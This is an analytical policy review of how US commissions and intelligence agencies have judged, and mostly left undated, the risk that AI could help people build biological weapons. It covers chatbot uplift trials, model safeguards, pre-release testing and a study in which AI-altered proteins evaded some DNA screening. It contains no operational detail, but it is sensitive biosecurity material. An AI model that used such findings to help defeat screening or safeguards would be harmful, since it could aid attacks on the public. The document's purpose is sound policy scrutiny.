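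The staff's judgement about experts has held up least well. They adapted their table from an explainer by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and cited no test of experts using chatbots. The rating was defensible in January 2024, when OpenAI's trial found no clear benefit for biologists. By 2026, Anthropic's trials had found a clear benefit, at least for written plans. A better written plan doesn't prove that someone could build a weapon, but the staff had rated whether there was any cause for concern, and the companies now think there is.

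White Paper 3 also considers the risk that a chatbot could help amateurs use a design tool to produce dangerous instructions. The paper calls this "still far from a reality" but describes a step towards it by the drug-discovery company Recursion, which had just announced a chatbot that controlled a set of design tools. The paper gives this little weight because only Recursion's employees could use the chatbot.

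AI agents could operate such tools by the time the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out, so the technology had been close. Little research has yet examined whether it helps amateurs do anything dangerous.

The staff's warning about experts using design tools has proved more accurate, although they wrote mostly about what such tools "could" do. In 2025, researchers showed that AI-altered proteins could get past some DNA screening programs. The caveat about harmful agents also remains accurate, since the working viruses researchers have designed with AI infect only bacteria.

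NSCEB staff deserve some credit for qualifying their judgement with "at this time", which acknowledged that it might change. They also urged developers to build safeguards before language models became more sophisticated. But they did not say what result would change their judgement or when they would reassess it.

### The "ChatGPT moment" for biology

NSCEB staff wrote in White Paper 4, *Policy Options for AIxBio*, that a breakthrough in AI for biotechnology was "likely in the near future" and that companies in the United States, China and elsewhere were pursuing a "ChatGPT moment" for biological design tools. They did not give a probability range for "likely" or define "near".

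White Paper 1, NSCEB's *Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024), gives the best description of the event. A model or group of models would revolutionise "all of biotechnology", making the development of drugs, foods and industrial chemicals faster and more accessible to industry experts. This standard is demanding, because a tool that transformed drug discovery but did nothing for food would not meet it.

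The commission later used "ChatGPT moment" in a different sense. In section 4.4 of its April 2025 final report, *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, it recalled ChatGPT's unprecedented popularity and the year the government took to create an AI safety institute. The phrase there seems to mean sudden mass use that catches the government unprepared.

The difference matters for security because amateurs would have design tools if these became as popular and easy to use as ChatGPT. White Paper 3 described a similar situation as far from reality. If the staff expected that kind of breakthrough, they would have called nearly the same event both distant and likely soon. Their forecasts are consistent only if they expected a faster tool for professionals, as White Paper 1 suggests.

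In April 2025, NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* stated in section 4.4 that biotechnology "has not yet reached" the moment. The report's opening praises AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind AI system that scientists have used to predict the structures of hundreds of millions of proteins, so the commission evidently did not think AlphaFold qualified.

It does not appear to have happened since, in either sense. The strongest candidate is the set of bacteriophage genomes that researchers designed with AI in 2025, but this was expert work on a small virus and did not transform how drugs, food and chemicals are made. No biological design tool has a public following close to ChatGPT's.

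The forecast for the "near future" had not come true 15 months later. It was at least premature if "near" meant about a year, but is still defensible if "near" meant five. In its final report, the commission wrote with more certainty that there "will be" a ChatGPT moment for biotechnology, but again gave no date.

### The proposed yearly assessment

White Paper 4 also suggested that US intelligence agencies assess future AI-related biological risks, and possible countermeasures, every year. The agencies would work with academic and industry experts and publish the result, possibly with a secret annex. NSCEB staff thought this would help justify oversight decisions and bring more people trained in both AI and biology into the agencies. The assessments would also have made later projections easier to check.

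A yearly report could have repeated the same questions and replaced a judgement like "at this time" once the answers changed.

The assessment does not appear to have been set up, but Congress adopted other ideas from the commission in the defence act for the 2025 financial year. NSCEB's *2024 End of Year Update* (2024) lists among them a rapid intelligence assessment of biotechnology in China and a Defense Department "sandbox" in which officials and companies could develop uses for AI in biotechnology. The department must also publish a yearly biotechnology plan, but NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024) describes the plan as covering matters such as barriers to adoption, not threats from AI.

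Other proposals in Congress have followed the same pattern. A House bill listed by Bill Sponsor called for a formal intelligence estimate of China's advances in biotechnology. According to GeneOnline, a 2025 intelligence bill called for a strategy against adversaries who exploit biotechnology. That strategy would be a plan for responding to threats rather than a regular measurement of risk.

The closest match is a Senate bill described in CongressDocket's *Analysis and recommendations relating to engineering biology risks*. It would add the risks of engineered biology, including misuse and accidents, to the biological threat assessment that the government updates every two years. But the requirement covers only the first update after the bill becomes law, so it would not produce a series of comparable assessments.

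### The response from biosecurity groups

Four organisations commented on the interim report and White Paper 4 in April 2024: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Federation of American Scientists, the biological programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Pannu and colleagues (2024) at Johns Hopkins supported most of the staff's proposals but thought the commission needed clearer priorities.

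They wanted it to focus on AI that could help someone cause a pandemic, either by bringing back viruses that no longer circulate or by creating new or enhanced ones. They argued that rules aimed at these dangers would leave most AI work in biology alone. White Paper 3, by contrast, sorted risks by user and tool and did not separate a weapon that might kill a few people from one that might spread around the world.

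Hopkins and colleagues also wanted the government to act earlier. The interim report had mentioned DNA synthesis screening and wastewater testing for signs of disease. Screening applies only when someone tries to turn a digital design into physical material, and wastewater testing works only after a pathogen has begun to spread. The four groups therefore asked for mandatory tests of highly capable AI models before release, as well as mandatory synthesis screening. They pointed out that it was unclear whether any US agency had authority to audit a model or act if it proved dangerous.

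The staff and Hopkins and colleagues also disagreed about China. The staff wanted to compare American biotechnology with that of rival countries and to set AI oversight so that the United States kept its advantage. Hopkins and colleagues accepted the comparison as useful information but objected to making it the main basis for oversight, which they thought should focus on protecting the public. The staff's approach makes sense if strict rules would simply move research to countries with weaker ones. It is less persuasive for pandemics, because a virus released anywhere could reach Americans.

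The two sides also differed over cloud laboratories, which run experiments remotely for outside researchers. White Paper 4 proposed a national network of them and described existing ones as potentially safe and secure places to work. Hopkins and colleagues supported the network but wanted checks on users and samples first, warning that such laboratories reduce the skill a user needs and have limited ways to verify the samples they receive. Their concern weakens the reassurance in White Paper 3, because a chatbot's inability to teach laboratory skills matters less if a cloud laboratory can do the work for the user.

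Hopkins and colleagues gave no date for AI-enabled misuse either. They called action on pandemic dangers an "urgent near-term minimum step" because of how severe a pandemic could be. They also supported the yearly intelligence assessment, but warned that assessments do not reduce risk by themselves.

### The National Academies study

The commission asked the National Academies to examine the use of AI in biotechnology for national security, according to AFCEA, an association for defence communications professionals. The Academies responded with the *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025). Its leading proposal was a large research network called BioCATALYST, which would combine AI, biotechnology and automated laboratories. A chapter on misuse discusses how to make such work safer.

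The study committee was cautious about the tests that companies and governments rely on. It called the evaluation of AI models before release "a new science" whose limits could cause a test to miss a dangerous ability or raise a false alarm. Biological design tools are especially hard to assess because it may take a laboratory experiment to find out whether a new protein design works or causes harm, while a person can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it.

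To show that an AI design tool could produce a dangerous design, researchers might have to make what it designed. If they test the design only on a computer, they can't be sure it would work. White Paper 3 had already acknowledged that nobody had shown whether risky AI-generated sequences could produce a harmful agent. This uncertainty helps explain why official bodies have made so few precise projections about design tools.

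The National Academies committee also judged that built-in model safeguards are immature and brittle, particularly when outsiders can download the model. It recommended that the BioCATALYST network use pre-release tests to decide who should have access to each model, with checks on users' identities and DNA orders. It wanted to give trusted researchers easier access and make would-be attackers easier to detect. The network would also consider whether to keep riskier algorithms in restricted or classified settings.

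In its discussion of AI safety, the committee did not estimate when AI would make a biological attack more likely. It was designing a research programme, which it could justify without such an estimate. A separate National Academies study, which the Defense Department sponsored, examined how much AI adds to biological risk.

### From the interim report to the final report

In its December 2023 interim report, the commission treated AI mainly as an opportunity for biotechnology. It was still exploring "whether and how" AI raised security concerns, and noted that other parts of government had already studied AI's risks in depth. It promised to examine over the next year how new technologies affected the ease of misuse.

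NSCEB gave no date for AI-enabled misuse in that report. Its closest statement on timing is that military uses of biotechnology "could pose threats to American forces in the not-too-distant future". This refers to rival states and to biotechnology as a whole, and it is too vague to check.

The commission published its final report on 8 April 2025, about four months later than planned, after holding more than 1,800 consultations and reviewing classified material. It proposed that the government spend at least $15 billion on biotechnology over five years. It also warned that the United States had to act "in the next three years", or by about April 2028, to remain competitive with China.

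The three-year deadline is about competition with China. The commission feared that China would come to control important medicines, industrial chemicals and other products, and that the United States might never catch up. The deadline is not an estimate of when AI might help someone build a biological weapon.

The China warning is also hard to check, because the commission wrote only that without swift action the United States would "risk" falling behind and "may never recover". The warning might also prompt measures that prevent the harm, as a warning about weapons might.

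The commission gave dates for the benefits it expected from biotechnology. It estimated that most people in the world would have used a product of new biotechnology by 2030, that fewer people would die of heart disease by 2045, and that robots would use biology to collect rare minerals from the moon and Mars by the 2050s. It gave no date for misuse, and raised the possibility of an engineered pathogen only by asking what would follow if an adversary used one. A general reluctance to make long-range forecasts therefore doesn't explain the missing date.

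Section 4.4, on protecting against harm, is mostly about slow and divided government. Officials took 13 years to update their guidance on gene synthesis screening and 10 to modernise oversight of certain risky research. They also relied on lists of dangerous organisms, which work poorly for unfamiliar ones. The commission believes Congress could create a single body in the Commerce Department to look for new risks, fund safety research and enforce screening.

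AI plays a small part in the section. NSCEB named AI-powered protein design as one reason to update old rules, and suggested using machine learning to judge how worrying a new genetic sequence is. It did not propose the mandatory tests of AI models that Hopkins and colleagues had requested, although the new body would test "advanced tools", which might include some models. It also did not report whether AI had made misuse easier since 2023, which it had promised to examine, and did not return to the staff's claims about chatbots.

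Elsewhere in the report, the commission wrote that the country must detect and characterise as wide a range of biological threats as possible, and do so early. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes this passage at the start of its argument about AI. The quoted sentence is about adversaries' misuse of biotechnology and does not mention AI or give a date.

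The commission was more open about changing its mind on China. The chair and vice chair wrote that they had considered the United States still ahead a little over a year earlier and now believed it was falling behind in key areas. Readers of any body's projections need the old judgement, the new one and an admission that they differ, but section 4.4 contains nothing similar on AI and biological weapons.

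### Statements in 2026

The commission was due to continue until June 2026, according to its interim report, but it was still publishing that November. Its list of recent work for 2026 includes items on critical minerals, biofertiliser, brain-computer interfaces and biological data. In March it listed a Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act, so the idea from White Paper 4 was still under consideration. None of the 2026 items has biosecurity, biological weapons or misuse in its title, whereas in 2024 the commission published two items on the security of gene synthesis.

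Titles are an imperfect guide, since a newsletter or testimony may cover a subject without naming it in the title. But the difference is striking because others were paying more attention to the problem. In June 2026, heads of leading AI companies joined scientists and AI sceptics in asking Congress to make synthesis screening mandatory, in a letter that Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reprinted as *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The White House issued its screening policy on 5 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The commission's final report had described the screening standards as voluntary as of February 2025, and the policy made that description partly out of date.

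The commission repeated its warning about China. OODA Loop's *Urgent action needed to maintain US global leadership over China* describes a later analysis that restated the three-year window. In July 2026 the commission reposted its full report, NSCEB (2026), which still called for action "in the next three years". The window had 21 months left, counting from the original publication, but a reader of the new copy could reasonably have thought the deadline was July 2029.

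## The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is "a privately funded entity", according to the Atlantic Council, the Washington think tank that has hosted it since September 2025. Unlike the similarly named NSCEB, it was not created by Congress, and no law defines what it studies. The commission has warned about epidemics and biological weapons since 2014. In July 2026 it wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape", but did not say when it expected anyone to use AI in an attack.

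### Former officials without official access

The commission's co-chairs are Tom Ridge, a former secretary of homeland security, and Donna Shalala, a former health secretary. In 2024 most of the others were former members of Congress. They know how government departments work, and as private citizens they can be blunter than serving officials. In 2024 they called BioWatch, the government's system for detecting airborne pathogens in large cities, "a waste of money".

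Their private status also limits their evidence. The commission did not review classified material for *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021). In *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), it left out even unclassified information if including it would have produced a classified statement, and it warned that its discussion of the threat was "necessarily high level and not highly specific". It relied on published work, public meetings and interviews, and used no statistical methods. Its five research questions for the 2024 report covered whether American priorities and spending were right, but not how likely an attack was or how soon one might come.

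The commission's writing about AI is experienced people's opinion of mostly public evidence. This has one advantage over an intelligence assessment, because outsiders can check the evidence if the commission identifies it.

Private donors fund the commission. *Sponsors / Donors*, a page on its old website, lists two current donors: Bavarian Nordic, which makes a vaccine against smallpox and mpox, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Past donors include Emergent and SIGA, which sell products against anthrax and smallpox. These companies could gain if the government took the commission's advice and spent more on vaccines and drugs for biological emergencies.

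Open Philanthropy had given the commission more than $13 million by August 2022, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2022). Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense General Support 2024* (2024) reports two more grants worth $4.6 million over two years. Open Philanthropy wrote on the page for an earlier grant that the commission "advocates for improvements" to biodefence policy. An advocate has good reason to warn early and loses little if the danger arrives late, so its claims need checking against their sources. But the donors' interests don't explain why the commission turned to AI, because a vaccine maker gains no more from a warning about chatbots than from one about bird flu.

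### From a defensive tool to a threat

In 2021 the commission asked the government to spend about $10 billion a year on fifteen technology priorities, from vaccines to better masks, to "effectively end the era of pandemic threats by 2030". Its report mentions AI only as a defensive tool. Software would search medical bulletins and social media for early signs of an outbreak, and machine learning would help investigators recognise engineered DNA and trace its source. The commission warned that biotechnology was making dangerous pathogens easier to obtain or modify, but did not link this to AI.

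In 2020 John O'Brien and Cassidy Nelson published a journal article on the risks of combining AI with biotechnology. The commission listed O'Brien among its staff and thanked Nelson for her help in its 2021 report, but it did not cite their article until 2026.

By April 2024 one of the commission's 36 recommendations was about AI, though it was not among those highlighted at the front of the *Blueprint*. In about two pages on AI, the commission wrote that it was "now possible" to use openly available AI to help develop new pathogens and biological weapons. As an example, it cited researchers who had changed a setting in an AI model for drug development and found that the model could propose chemical weapons. This result shows that an AI model can suggest harmful molecules, but it is little evidence of whether one can help someone grow a pathogen.

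The claim also went further than the evidence available at the time. Three months earlier, RAND and OpenAI had found no statistically significant benefit from chatbots in written planning, and the NSCEB's staff had concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk. Because "help" could mean almost any contribution, the commission's sentence also covers experts using design tools, and it is easier to defend in that case.

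Two phrases about timing in the *Blueprint* sound more definite than they are. The commission wrote that bad actors "may soon" be able to design, build and test a pathogen without doing any of the work by hand. Nothing of the kind is publicly known 31 months later, which is consistent with "may". The commission also wrote that the question was "not if, but when" the country would face another biological event. It counted natural pandemics as well as attacks, so a severe strain of influenza could fulfill that prediction.

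The report gives a date for an attack only in its fictional opening, an imaginary congressional hearing into attacks on 4 July 2025 in which an unknown enemy kills at least 280,000 Americans with a modified virus. The story does not mention AI. The commission called it hypothetical, so the absence of an attack on that day does not count as a failed forecast. Outside the story, the commission expected biological threats to increase "in the coming years", according to Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024).

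The commission made AI a separate priority on 7 July 2026, when it published the web page *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026). The page introduces *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), a four-page addition to the commission's 2021 programme. HSToday's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort* says AI was the first new priority in five years. The commission's director sits on HSToday's editorial board, so the article is not an independent source.

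| | January 2021 | April 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of AI | A tool for surveillance and for tracing attacks | One of 36 recommendations | Sixteenth technology priority, and an aid to the other fifteen |
| AI as a threat | Not mentioned | Can "now" help develop biological weapons | Shortens timelines and improves attackers' plans |
| Date for the threat | None | None ("may soon") | None |
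| Date for ending pandemics | 2030 | Within ten years | None |

The commission was late to focus on AI. The 2024 report lists public meetings going back to 2014, and none has AI in its title or description. The commission's list of reports shows none mainly about AI before the July 2026 update, which came more than a year after Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The commission was probably responding to what AI companies had already said and done, and the update adds no new measurements.

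The commission gives dates, at least for its remedies (see the bottom row of the table). In 2021 it thought the country could end pandemics by 2030. In 2024 it still said this would take ten years, which moved the end date to about 2034.

### The meeting of 4 June 2026

A month before the update, the commission met in Washington to discuss AI and biological threats. The Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026) gives the agenda, which lists eleven witnesses on four panels.

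| Subject | Witnesses listed |
|---|---|
| Where AI might help an attacker, and companies' safeguards | Richard Johnson (OpenAI), Justin Taylor (Anthropic) |
| How AI changes adversaries' choices | Kevin Esvelt (MIT and SecureBio), John Parachini (RAND), Ryan Ritterson (formerly Deloitte and Gryphon Scientific) |
| Defences beyond DNA screening | Allison Berke (RAND), Matt McKnight (Perimeter Systems), Jake Jordan (Nuclear Threat Initiative), Sarah Carter (Federation of American Scientists) |
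| Computing, cloud services and outside evaluation | Jonas Sandbrink (Sentinel Bio, formerly AISI), Lala Qadir (Microsoft) |

The commission had chosen well-informed speakers. RAND had run one of the first planning trials, SecureBio had developed the virology test, and Sentinel Bio had helped fund the laboratory trial with novices. Sandbrink had introduced the term "biological design tool" three years earlier. No one on the list was a serving government official, although the council said it would announce more speakers.

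No published account appears to quote a witness on when AI would make an attack more likely. The council did not stream the meeting and promised a recording later. The organisers wrote in the announcement that "our enemies can leverage these tools" to help create biological weapons, but they wrote this before anyone had testified, so it is neither a witness's view nor a finding.

The commission gave its own views after the meeting, and they included no dates either. Shalala said that without investment and clear policy, AI "could benefit the attacker before it benefits the defender". Ridge said AI was changing the calculations of states and other adversaries, and that the federal government was "simply not equipped" for such rapid change, HSToday reported. The commission's update attributes no opinion to any witness. It cites the meeting once, in an endnote to a sentence about how little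 the United States has invested in evaluating AI models. The update therefore doesn't show that OpenAI, RAND or anyone else at the meeting endorsed what the commission wrote about the threat.

The day before the meeting, industry leaders and others published their open letter to Congress on synthesis screening. Its 69 signatories argued that screening mattered more as AI and biotechnology converged and orders for synthetic DNA increased, according to a summary by NSCEB (2026). The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, was much stronger and described the executives as warning Congress that AI was making it "too easy" to create bioweapons. Neither version gives a date for the threat, and neither do the commission's statements.

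### Checking the July 2026 update

The update has seven endnotes, but most of its main claims about the threat have none.

| Claim | Endnote | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI compresses the time needed to develop capabilities that once took years of expertise and costly laboratories | None | Supported for some writing and design, unproven for laboratory work |
| In trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger weapons acquisition plans with AI | None | Plausible, but the trials are not named |
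| "That gap closed" in "mere months" | None | Unclear, and unsupported on any literal reading |
| AI-redesigned proteins kept their function and got past most screening programs | The 2025 screening study | Overstated |

In its claim about timelines, the commission did not specify a capability, a starting point or an amount of time saved. AISI's findings support a narrower claim, that AI saves time in writing protocols and perhaps in designing DNA. But the commission also mentioned "costly laboratory infrastructure", and a chatbot does not replace equipment such as incubators.

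"Controlled uplift trials" probably refers mainly to Anthropic's work. But novices in Anthropic's trials improved only somewhat, and the clearer results came from people with doctorates, who do not have "modest scientific backgrounds". AISI found a large effect in untrained people, but it concerned a protocol for one laboratory procedure, which is a small part of an acquisition plan. The commission may have meant a trial that fits its description better, perhaps one it heard about in testimony. It gives no endnote, so readers cannot look up how many people took part, who judged the plans or how large the difference was.

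The update comes closest to a judgement about timing when it says a gap closed in "mere months", but it does not make clear which gap. The sentence mentions only the gap between people with AI and people without it. If that gap had closed, AI would no longer be helping, which is the opposite of the commission's point. The commission may have meant the gap between a novice's plan and one that would work, but in Anthropic's 2026 trial, judges did not consider even the experts' best plans fully workable. It may instead have meant the gap between novices and experts, but no public study appears to have followed both groups' plans through several generations of models.

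The commission may have meant only that the benefit from AI grew quickly. That is a reasonable reading of the trials, which found no clear benefit in early 2024 but significant results two years later. The trials used different tasks and different kinds of people, though, so part of the apparent growth could come from the change in method. The commission also gave no first or last month, so readers cannot convert "mere months" into a rate or use it to make predictions.

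The screening claim does have a source, but the commission overstated it. It wrote that each redesigned protein "retained its function", but Wittmann and colleagues never made the proteins. It wrote that "most" commercial programs failed to detect the new sequences, whereas the researchers found that some programs missed many of them. It also omitted the repair the software's makers had made before the study appeared. The commission's wider point still holds, because some sequences got through even after the repair, but someone who read only the update would think the gap in screening was still as large as when the researchers found it.

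Other endnotes are odd choices for the claims they accompany. The commission cited the Virology Capabilities Test, which is not an uplift trial, in its call for "repeatable uplift trials measured against meaningful baselines". For its claim that specialised biological models can do some tasks faster and more cheaply than any earlier method, it cited two OpenAI announcements about the company's own products. A third OpenAI publication, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), supports a passage on sharing threat information between companies and government. OpenAI published it on the day its employee was due to testify. The company knows its models better than outsiders do, but it also benefits if the government decides that AI is essential to biodefence.

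### Do better plans mean greater capability?

The update defines uplift in terms of a person's "ability to cause biological harm", but a trial of written plans measures only how good the plans are.

Suppose that 1,000 people wanted to carry out an attack, and that AI raised the number who could write a workable plan from 200 to 600, but only 50 could do the laboratory work. If planning and laboratory skills were unrelated, the number of people with both would rise from about 10 to about 30. If all 50 people with laboratory skills could already plan without AI, the number would stay at 50. A trial that measured only planning could give the same result in both cases.

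The second case may describe experts better, since people who can do difficult laboratory work have usually learned to plan it as well. A group like Aum Shinrikyo might be an exception, if Mouton and colleagues are right about why it failed. So planning trials do provide evidence about one obstacle, and the commission was right to take them seriously.

They are weak evidence for the broader claim that AI has transformed the threat. The commission did not mention the novice trial, which tested the laboratory step directly and was published five months before the update. Because the update relies on "controlled uplift trials", the commission should have told readers that the best-known laboratory trial had a different result. It could fairly have argued that the trial's models were out of date.

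### The case for and against undated warnings

The best argument for the commission's practice of warning without giving a date is its own history. In October 2015 it warned that the United States was not ready for a serious biological event, and COVID-19 arrived just over four years later. If the commission had had to name a year, it would probably have picked the wrong one, and officials might have relaxed once that year had passed. The commission wrote in its 2024 report that the 2015 warning "may have seemed theoretical and alarmist at the time". Anyone who acted on that warning would have been better prepared, whatever they believed about timing.

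Preparation is also slow. The 2021 programme would take ten years, so a government that waits for proof of danger will start too late. Nobody has a sound method for predicting when an AI-enabled attack will happen, because the timing depends on the decisions of a few people acting in secret as well as on technology. A commission without access to intelligence is especially poorly placed to guess, and an invented year would give its readers false confidence.

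These arguments are strongest for defences that help whatever the cause of an outbreak. Cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and better surveillance would repay their cost in a natural pandemic even if no terrorist ever used AI. The arguments are weaker for the AI-specific items in the update, such as marking AI-designed sequences so that investigators can trace them. Those items have little value against natural diseases, so the case for funding them now depends on how likely AI-enabled misuse is and how soon it might happen.

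The lack of dates also makes it hard to decide what to do first. In the *Blueprint*, the commission made 185 detailed proposals and admitted that the government could not carry them all out at once. Its warning is equally compatible with AI helping attackers within two years or in fifteen. Officials who expected it within two years would sensibly start with DNA screening and tests of new models, while those who expected it in fifteen could put more money into research that takes a decade to produce results.

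Readers also can't tell whether the danger has changed. The commission said in April 2024 that AI could "now" help develop biological weapons, and in July 2026 that language models could "now" provide "meaningful technical guidance across the pathogen engineering process". If the first statement was right, the second describes less of a change than it implies. If the models became useful only between the two reports, the 2024 statement was premature, though the commission has not said so.

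The commission's 2026 report on the anniversary of the anthrax letters, which killed five people in 2001, does not appear to settle this. The Atlantic Council lists the report as *Twenty-five years after anthrax, the US still is not prepared for a biological attack*, and the council's summary discusses general preparedness and does not mention AI.

The commission could have been more specific without inventing a year. It could have named one result that would make it more worried, such as a quarter of novices completing the central tasks in a repeat of the laboratory trial, and one that would reassure it. It could also have given a probability for a stated period, as the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey did for 2028, and promised to revise it. In 2024 it had asked for something similar, a federal assessment of AI and biological risk that officials would update and send to Congress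 every year. The commission did not repeat that request in its update, but the repeatable trials it calls for could partly serve the same purpose if researchers ran the same test on each new generation of models and published the results.

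## US intelligence and homeland security threat assessments

None of the US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessments from 2023 to 2026 appears to give a likelihood or a date for an AI-enabled biological attack, even though the agencies can use secret reporting and a directive defines their probability words. The private Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense lacks both advantages. The Department of Homeland Security addressed the subject in a separate 2024 report, but wrote mostly about what AI "may" do.

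### The Annual Threat Assessments

ODNI writes the assessment for Congress each year on behalf of all the intelligence agencies.

| Edition | Biological weapons | Actors named | AI | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | New technology could enable novel weapons | States, including North Korea | Not among the technologies listed as enabling new weapons | None in that passage |
| 2024 | New technology could enable novel threats | Russia, China, Iran, North Korea; terrorists have an "interest" | Advancing rapidly, like biotechnology | In general terms only |
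| 2025 | State programmes | Russia, China, Iran, North Korea | Influence operations, surveillance, military uses | None |
| 2026 | State programmes; new technology could lead to novel threats | Russia, China, North Korea; Iran's research | Could aid weapons design | None |

ODNI's *2023 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* came out on 8 March 2023, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and before most of the public debate about chatbots and weapons. The agencies thought rapid advances in dual-use technology could enable novel biological weapons, according to WTTL's summary, *Intelligence Threat Assessment Released*. They named bioinformatics (the use of computing to analyse biological data), synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing, but not AI. They also worried that North Korea might use chemical or biological weapons in a war or a secret attack, ThePrint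 reported.

The next edition came closest to making a connection. In its foreword, quoted by HSToday, ODNI wrote that AI and biotechnology "in particular, are rapidly advancing" and that convergence between scientific fields would "probably" produce further breakthroughs. On the US intelligence community's scale, "probably" means 55–80%, so this is a forecast with a defined probability. However, it gives no date and covers scientific breakthroughs in general, from new cancer drugs to new weapons.

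The American Institute of Physics summary *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* paraphrases the agencies as warning that novel technologies could expand access to weapons of mass destruction. This resembles the argument that chatbots could help novices make biological weapons, but weapons of mass destruction also include nuclear and chemical weapons, and "access" could refer to governments or individuals.

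The passage on biological weapons in ODNI's *2024 Intelligence Community Annual Threat Assessment* (2024) lists the same four technologies as the year before, again without AI. The agencies judged that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea could probably produce and use pathogens and toxins. In the section on terrorism, they wrote that terrorists would "maintain an interest" in chemical, biological and radioactive attacks, and that extremists were sharing instructions "of varied credibility" for toxic or radioactive weapons. ODNI did not discuss there whether a good chatbot might give extremists better instructions.

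ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), published after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, switched to discussing biological weapons country by country. The agencies thought that China "most likely" had relevant capabilities, Russia's chemical and biological threat was growing, Iran very likely aimed to continue offensive research, and North Korea might use the weapons it had. The assessment no longer included the sentences about new technologies and terrorists' interest in biological materials.

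That year, the agencies judged that the Chinese military probably planned to use large language models to create fake news and imitate people, and reported that Russia was using AI to make deepfakes and counter drones. In the chapter on China, a paragraph on AI is followed by one on biotechnology, which covers China's economic ambitions and its collection of genetic data. ODNI drew no weapons-related connection between the two technologies.

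ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has a separate section on AI, and Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called AI a major subtheme. ODNI wrote that AI "has the potential to aid in weapons and systems design". That sentence is about the defence industry and does not name a type of weapon, though it could be applied to biology.

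The 2026 section on weapons of mass destruction attributed the biological threat to states. The agencies judged that China, North Korea and Russia probably had the knowledge and capability to make and use traditional pathogens and toxins. They wrote that before the US-led military operation that began in late February, Iran had not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes. The section again included the sentence about new technologies, with the same four examples and a new warning about accidental releases.

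The agencies also wrote that the most likely terrorist attack in the United States would come from someone acting alone. Chatbots might help such attackers most, since they have no colleagues to ask, but the terrorism section does not mention biological weapons or AI. ODNI could have discussed this possibility using published evidence alone, because it gathered information until 14 March 2026, three months after AISI's report on laboratory protocols and a month after the results of the novice trial.

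Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to a Senate committee on 18 March. Her prepared remarks appear in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). She told senators that AI could aid weapons design and later said that the threat from chemical and biological capabilities was growing, but she didn't connect the two statements.

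Gabbard was more definite about computer crime, saying that AI would "likely accelerate" threats there. She described an August 2025 case in which attackers used an AI tool to extort money or concessions by threatening victims' data. The agencies are evidently willing to use a word like "likely" about an AI threat when they can point to a real case, and they had no public case in biology.

### What repeated wording can hide

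The assessments arguably covered AI all along under "bioinformatics", a field that now uses a great deal of machine learning and would include many biological design tools. If so, the agencies raised Sandbrink's concern about skilled users as early as 2023. In 2023 and 2024 they wrote that these technologies "could enable" novel weapons or threats, and in 2026 that they "could lead to" novel threats. Researchers used AI to write complete virus genomes between the 2023 and 2026 assessments, but the wording does not show whether the agencies thought the danger had increased.

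The judgement on North Korea has a similar history. In 2023 the agencies worried that it might use chemical or biological weapons "during a conflict or in an unconventional or clandestine attack". They used almost the same words in 2025. In 2026 ODNI applied the phrase only to chemical weapons, but Gabbard also applied it to biological weapons in her remarks. The narrower wording could reflect a change in the evidence or just an edit for length.

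Some of the judgements about states are precise enough to score in principle. In 2025 the agencies used "very likely", which means 80–95%, in their judgement about Iran's research aims, but scoring it would require knowing what Iran's leaders intended, which outsiders don't. Their phrase for China that year, "most likely possesses", is not on the American scale of probability terms. In 2026 they changed it to "probably possesses", which means 55–80%. If "most likely" was meant to be stronger than "likely", they had lowered their estimate, but they may only have tidied up the language. None of the biological judgements in the 2024, 2025 or 2026 editions comes with a confidence level.

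### The Homeland Threat Assessments

The Department of Homeland Security publishes its own yearly report, the Homeland Threat Assessment. It covers dangers inside the United States, so a judgement about a lone attacker using a chatbot would fit there.

The Department of Homeland Security has published a threat assessment every year since 2020, but in early 2026 it had not yet released its latest edition, according to Raw Story's *Shock as leaked doc shows Trump's DHS considers Americans nation's 'main threat'* (2026). The article relies on the journalist Ken Klippenstein, who had obtained a leaked copy and drew attention to its focus on terrorism arising from "class-based or economic grievances". The article mentions neither AI nor biological weapons, but it is a second-hand summary with a different focus, so the full document may well mention both. Unless the department publishes the assessment,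 the public cannot use it as a warning or later hold the department to account for its judgements.

### The 2024 report on AI and weapons of mass destruction

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The resulting report is the Department of Homeland Security's most detailed public treatment of AI-enabled biological threats. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote it, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. The White House received it in April 2024, as Axios' *DHS* (2024) reports, and the full version became public on 24 June.

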